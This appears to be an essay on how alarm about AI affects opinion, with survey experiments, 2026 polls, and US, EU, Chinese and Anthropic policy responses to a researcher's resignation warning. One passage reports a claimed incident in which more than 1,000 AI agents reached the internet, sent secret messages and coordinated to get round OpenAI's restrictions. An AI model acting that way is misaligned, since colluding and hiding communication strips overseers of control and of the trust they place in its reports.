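| Battiston and colleagues | A pessimistic speech, against none | Job losses mentioned more often, by 12 points | Demand for intervention up 6.7 points, gone two months later | No reliable change in willingness to sign a petition |
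| Brodeur and colleagues | A text on electricity use, against none | Expected effect on the environment down 29 points out of 200 | Support for rules up 5 points out of 200 | Chatbot use down 9 points out of 200, appliances unchanged |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like wording, against plain | Almost no change | Not asked | Not asked |
| Hou and colleagues | Articles on catastrophe, before and after | AI's effect on society rated worse | Not asked | Not asked |
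| Kestin and Soares | A talk on extinction, before and after | Average risk estimate up 6 points out of 100 | "Global priority" up from 93% to 96% | Not asked |

Texts that give people a new reason to worry about AI easily increase worry, but they increase support for rules much less, perhaps partly because so many people already want rules. If 85% of the British public favours stronger laws, an alarming article can persuade at most the other 15%.

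Whether alarm raises support for a ban is unknown. Bingaman and colleagues asked about banning AI but combined the answers with those on development and research funding, and the warning made no reliable difference to the total. FrameWorks asked about halting AI at existing companies until somebody had assessed its ethical effects, but did not publish how the different texts affected the answers. The British survey found that 78% of people would let the government investigate, audit and halt risky systems, but people who support that power do not necessarily want to ban AI.

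None of these experiments compares invasion, alien or war wording about AI with a literal control. The closest wording to an invading army is in the pessimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues wrote, in which a politician promises that "the march of technology" will not "trample on the livelihoods of our citizens". But the optimistic speech mentions the march too, and nobody read a version of either speech without it. The experiment on the race with China has no literal control either, because its control group also read about an arms race.

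The missing experiment would be easy to run. Half the participants could read an article saying that software agents "have spread through" the region's banks and now answer a third of customers' calls. The other half could read the same article with "have invaded" in place of "have spread through". In half of each group's articles, the reporter would also name the company that sells the agents and the managers who bought them. Participants would then rate a ban, compulsory safety tests and subsidies for AI separately. If "invaded" raised worry only when the company and managers weren't named, that would support the objection that invasion language hides who is responsible. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, the researchers would need about 1,570 people for each of the four versions, or some 6,300 in all, which is fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited.

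## The warnings of autumn 2026 and the policies proposed after them

In September 2026 a warning about AI reached a far larger audience than any experiment has. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the software blog essay *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Over the next three months politicians and companies proposed bans, tests, a delay and new computing centres, some in response to the alarm and others already under way.

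### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI, and had joined Anthropic only in July. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his warning that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, and accused executives of toning down their fears for the press.

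He also wrote that staff at Anthropic understand the danger but carry on because they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. He thought fixing this might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Of the five features of an invasion frame, the posts have a threatened "we" (everyone) and a remedy, but no outsider and no border. Coxon blames his former employers. He talks about a race between companies and wants it to stop, whereas politicians who talk about a race with China want to win it.

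The comparison with an alien species came a few days later, in a television interview. The Hindi newspaper Jagran quotes him in *'हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे'* (2026) as saying that people have compared superintelligence to summoning an alien species, and that an alien mind we don't fully understand is frightening even without a specific scenario. The headline, which means "We are summoning an alien", presents the comparison as his own claim, though he was repeating what others had said. Sanguinetti and Palomo, who measured fear of AI by scoring headlines alone, would have scored this report as more alarming than the interview was.

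### Doomsday in the headlines

English-language editors mostly wrote about death. Stanciuc (2026) kept the companies in the headline, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* broke down a "doomsday warning". Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that AI could "exterminate humanity". The Information called Coxon a doomsayer in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, which invites readers to doubt him. Tom's Hardware put the risk of extinction at over 10% in its headline and joked underneath that this was slightly less than the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs.

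"Exterminate" comes closest to invasion language because it implies intent, whereas Coxon had written only that AI could kill. "Apocalypse" and "doomsday" are less useful to anyone who wants a policy because they suggest that nothing can be done, while an invasion has a border to defend.

Two days after the resignation, Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that such posts leave the public anxious and that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. The complaint is only half right, because Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban. But Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, points out that Coxon addressed his closing appeal to his former colleagues. Someone who doesn't work at an AI company could do little with it. Flusberg and colleagues had warned that alarm without advice can make people withdraw.

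Others had given similar warnings before Coxon. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 reached 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. paddo thinks Coxon's posts spread so much further because people who still worked at the companies agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan clearly on track. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

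This is a good explanation, though *The Wall Street Journal* also helped by publishing an article, 18 minutes before Coxon posted, that quoted him. If paddo is right, the posts spread because of who confirmed them rather than how Coxon phrased them.

### Polls on either side of September

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before they had heard of Coxon. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little. Only 17% of all respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 42% expected a negative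 one. Even among the few who expected a very positive effect, 43% said the government had done too little.

A Politico poll from before September found that 44% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly, according to *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto. In October AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). These two polls alone do not establish that the September warnings turned a minority view into a majority one.

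The two polls can't support that conclusion. Different pollsters asked different people, and wording and answer choices can easily shift a result by several points. The Annenberg survey also has a margin of error of 3.5 points either way, and the margin for the difference between two surveys of that size is about 5 points.

Asking the same question both times would solve only part of the problem, because much else happened in those weeks. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and its president said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people. Candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections. Worry about AI was also rising for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's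 effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

If a daily poll had found that the share answering "too fast" rose from 45% in the week before 8 September to 52% in the week after, that would be good evidence that the week's news changed opinion, but it wouldn't show that the wording did. Readers had learned that a senior safety researcher at a leading company thought AI might well kill everyone, which would worry people however a reporter phrased it. Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to isolate the effect of wording, which would randomly assign readers to see the same article under one of two headlines, such as "doomsday warning" and "safety complaint".

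### Proposals to ban or pause AI

Senator Bernie Sanders had drafted a bill in March 2026, before Coxon's warning, to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI. The bill, his office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences" in its opening findings. According to BeInCrypto, some Democrats rejected the bill because of competition with China.

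On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that people in industry and government were calling for a pause by the time the sponsors released the bill on 23 September. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The alarm did not lead to the bill but probably brought it attention and allies.

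Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also halt other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy their systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar's summary compares with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

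The summary defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. Sanders and Casar include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model only as good as a capable person at most kinds of office work could therefore fall under a permanent ban.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a related objection. The bill also prohibits any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, and the first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models can automate such research. If so, the bill would outlaw models that people already use. Because it covers possessing a system as well as developing one, it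 could also apply to customers.

Reason's reading of the text looks right. It will matter less to people who want advanced development to stop anyway, but forbidding a company to build its next model is a much smaller step than taking away its current one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, also thinks the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and perhaps a pause of some years, but opposes a permanent ban.

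In November Casar made a narrower proposal, posting "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He later said that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. The day before his post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Casar was responding to that estimate rather than to September's headlines.

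In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI* (2026). A president gains legal powers by declaring an emergency, as Trump did at the Mexican border in 2019, but a senator can use the term only to persuade people.

### The wording of the bills

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar describe AI as something that could escape human control from the inside, rather than as an invader, and they blame American businessmen. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, they promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) includes a complaint about a "handful of Big Tech CEOs" writing their own rules.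 Coverage also borrowed the nuclear comparison, with Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* likening the proposal to treating superintelligence as enriched uranium.

The sponsors made AI sound like a hostile group in one passage. Their statement describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors quoted three of the messages, including "We should obey collective", and presumably picked the strangest. Still, the incident counts against the idea that copies of an AI system are too separate to act together, which is one of the objections to calling AI a "species" or a "civilisation".

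Representative Brad Sherman's language came closer to the alien image, but he asked for much less. In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, he says his bill is about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. His remedy, as the title suggests, is research and threat assessment.

### Tests, standards and a delayed training run

Other American politicians proposed conditions on AI rather than a ban. Senators introduced the most detailed of their bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025, before the warnings. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would require developers to hand over material such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A developer that deployed a system without complying would pay at least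 $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says officials would also have to draw up options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. The bill was still in committee in spring 2026.

State governors could act without Congress. On 18 September Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and four days later Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate AI in Maryland. Cappelletti describes both as potential presidential candidates in 2028, so they had reasons to act besides fear of AI.

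On 12 September Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which described limits Anthropic was placing on itself. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and as an experiment it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on capabilities.

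Anthropic's six-week training delay may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies are not waiting. The delay is also much less than the temporary ban that Coxon mentioned, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

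Amodei's title uses "frontier" in the industry's sense, the limit of what AI can do. In an invasion story, people defend the frontier, but AI companies push this one outward themselves, so slowing down is a more natural remedy than fighting back.

### Measures to build faster

President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, which put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", the term for what Sanders wanted to outlaw. The next day, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Trump's main measures to speed up building, including his attempt to override state AI laws, came before Coxon's warning.

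At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned to spend about €30 billion on seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). Later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe risked falling further behind, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The envoy's plan would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030.

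This language describes a race without an enemy. Whoever is behind in a race has a reason to speed up even if nobody ahead means any harm, and a warning about extinction does not weaken that reason.

### China's standards and the *Qiushi* essay

Cappelletti describes the prospect that China would carry on while America slows down as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. In November Chinese officials gave some evidence against that prospect. On the 3rd, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of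 escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The essay and the American bills both use the language of escape and lost control, and neither describes the other country as the source of the danger. This matters because a government may be careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too. The essay is a weak reason to expect that, because it binds nobody and a government could publish the same words to get its rival to slow down.

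Hopkins argues that AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons were, because a few American companies do the most advanced work and their researchers know one another. Coxon is also optimistic about agreements between American companies. But China has strong developers too, and such an agreement would not include them. Sanders made a comparison that is better on this point, telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had managed to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that America could do something similar now.

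The table shows where each response stood in early December 2026, as far as the public record goes.

| Response | Kind of policy | How its authors describe the danger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Restriction | Lost control, reckless companies | Bill, not law |
| Casar's ban on self-improving AI | Restriction | Lost control | Planned for the next Congress |
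| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Responsible development | Accidents and lost control | In committee in spring 2026 |
| Sherman's research bill | Responsible development | A "creature" with its own aims | Earlier bill |
| Anthropic's delay | Responsible development | Progress outrunning safety | In effect, but voluntary |
| China's safety standards | Responsible development | Not known in detail | Announced |
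| European computing centres | Acceleration | Falling behind | Planned |

Newsom's order is the only new measure from these weeks that clearly had legal force, and it sped up the implementation of an existing California law.

### Whether the alarm was exaggerated or served the companies

Some critics suspected a publicity campaign, pointing to the *Wall Street Journal* article and to three AI policy accounts that shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. They also alleged links to groups that fund safety advocacy. paddo replies that people who resign with a message commonly brief a newspaper first, but concedes that nobody has answered the claims about funding. Even if Coxon had help with publicity, that would not explain why Hubinger and others still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

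A more serious criticism is that talk of extinction helps AI companies. It makes their products sound immensely powerful, and it supports Anthropic's founding argument that responsible people should build dangerous technology before irresponsible people do. paddo observes that Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger and then published a plan to keep building.

Coxon is an unlikely advertiser for the companies, however, because he left before his first shares vested and raised the possibility of a ban that would stop them from improving their models. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan clearly on track is also poor advertising. Even sincere warnings can benefit a company, though, because investors may hear only that the technology is powerful.

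Hubinger's 10% is also one informed person's estimate, which nobody can check against past cases. Anyone who trusts his judgement should take it seriously. Reports of agents breaking out of their restrictions are firmer evidence, but they show that companies can lose control of current systems, which is a long way from extinction.

Anthropic's next decision may help show how seriously it takes the alarm. The company has given itself until January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said the delay would last "at least" six weeks. If the work is unfinished by then, Anthropic will have to choose between a longer delay, which costs money, and a training run it has said it is not ready for.
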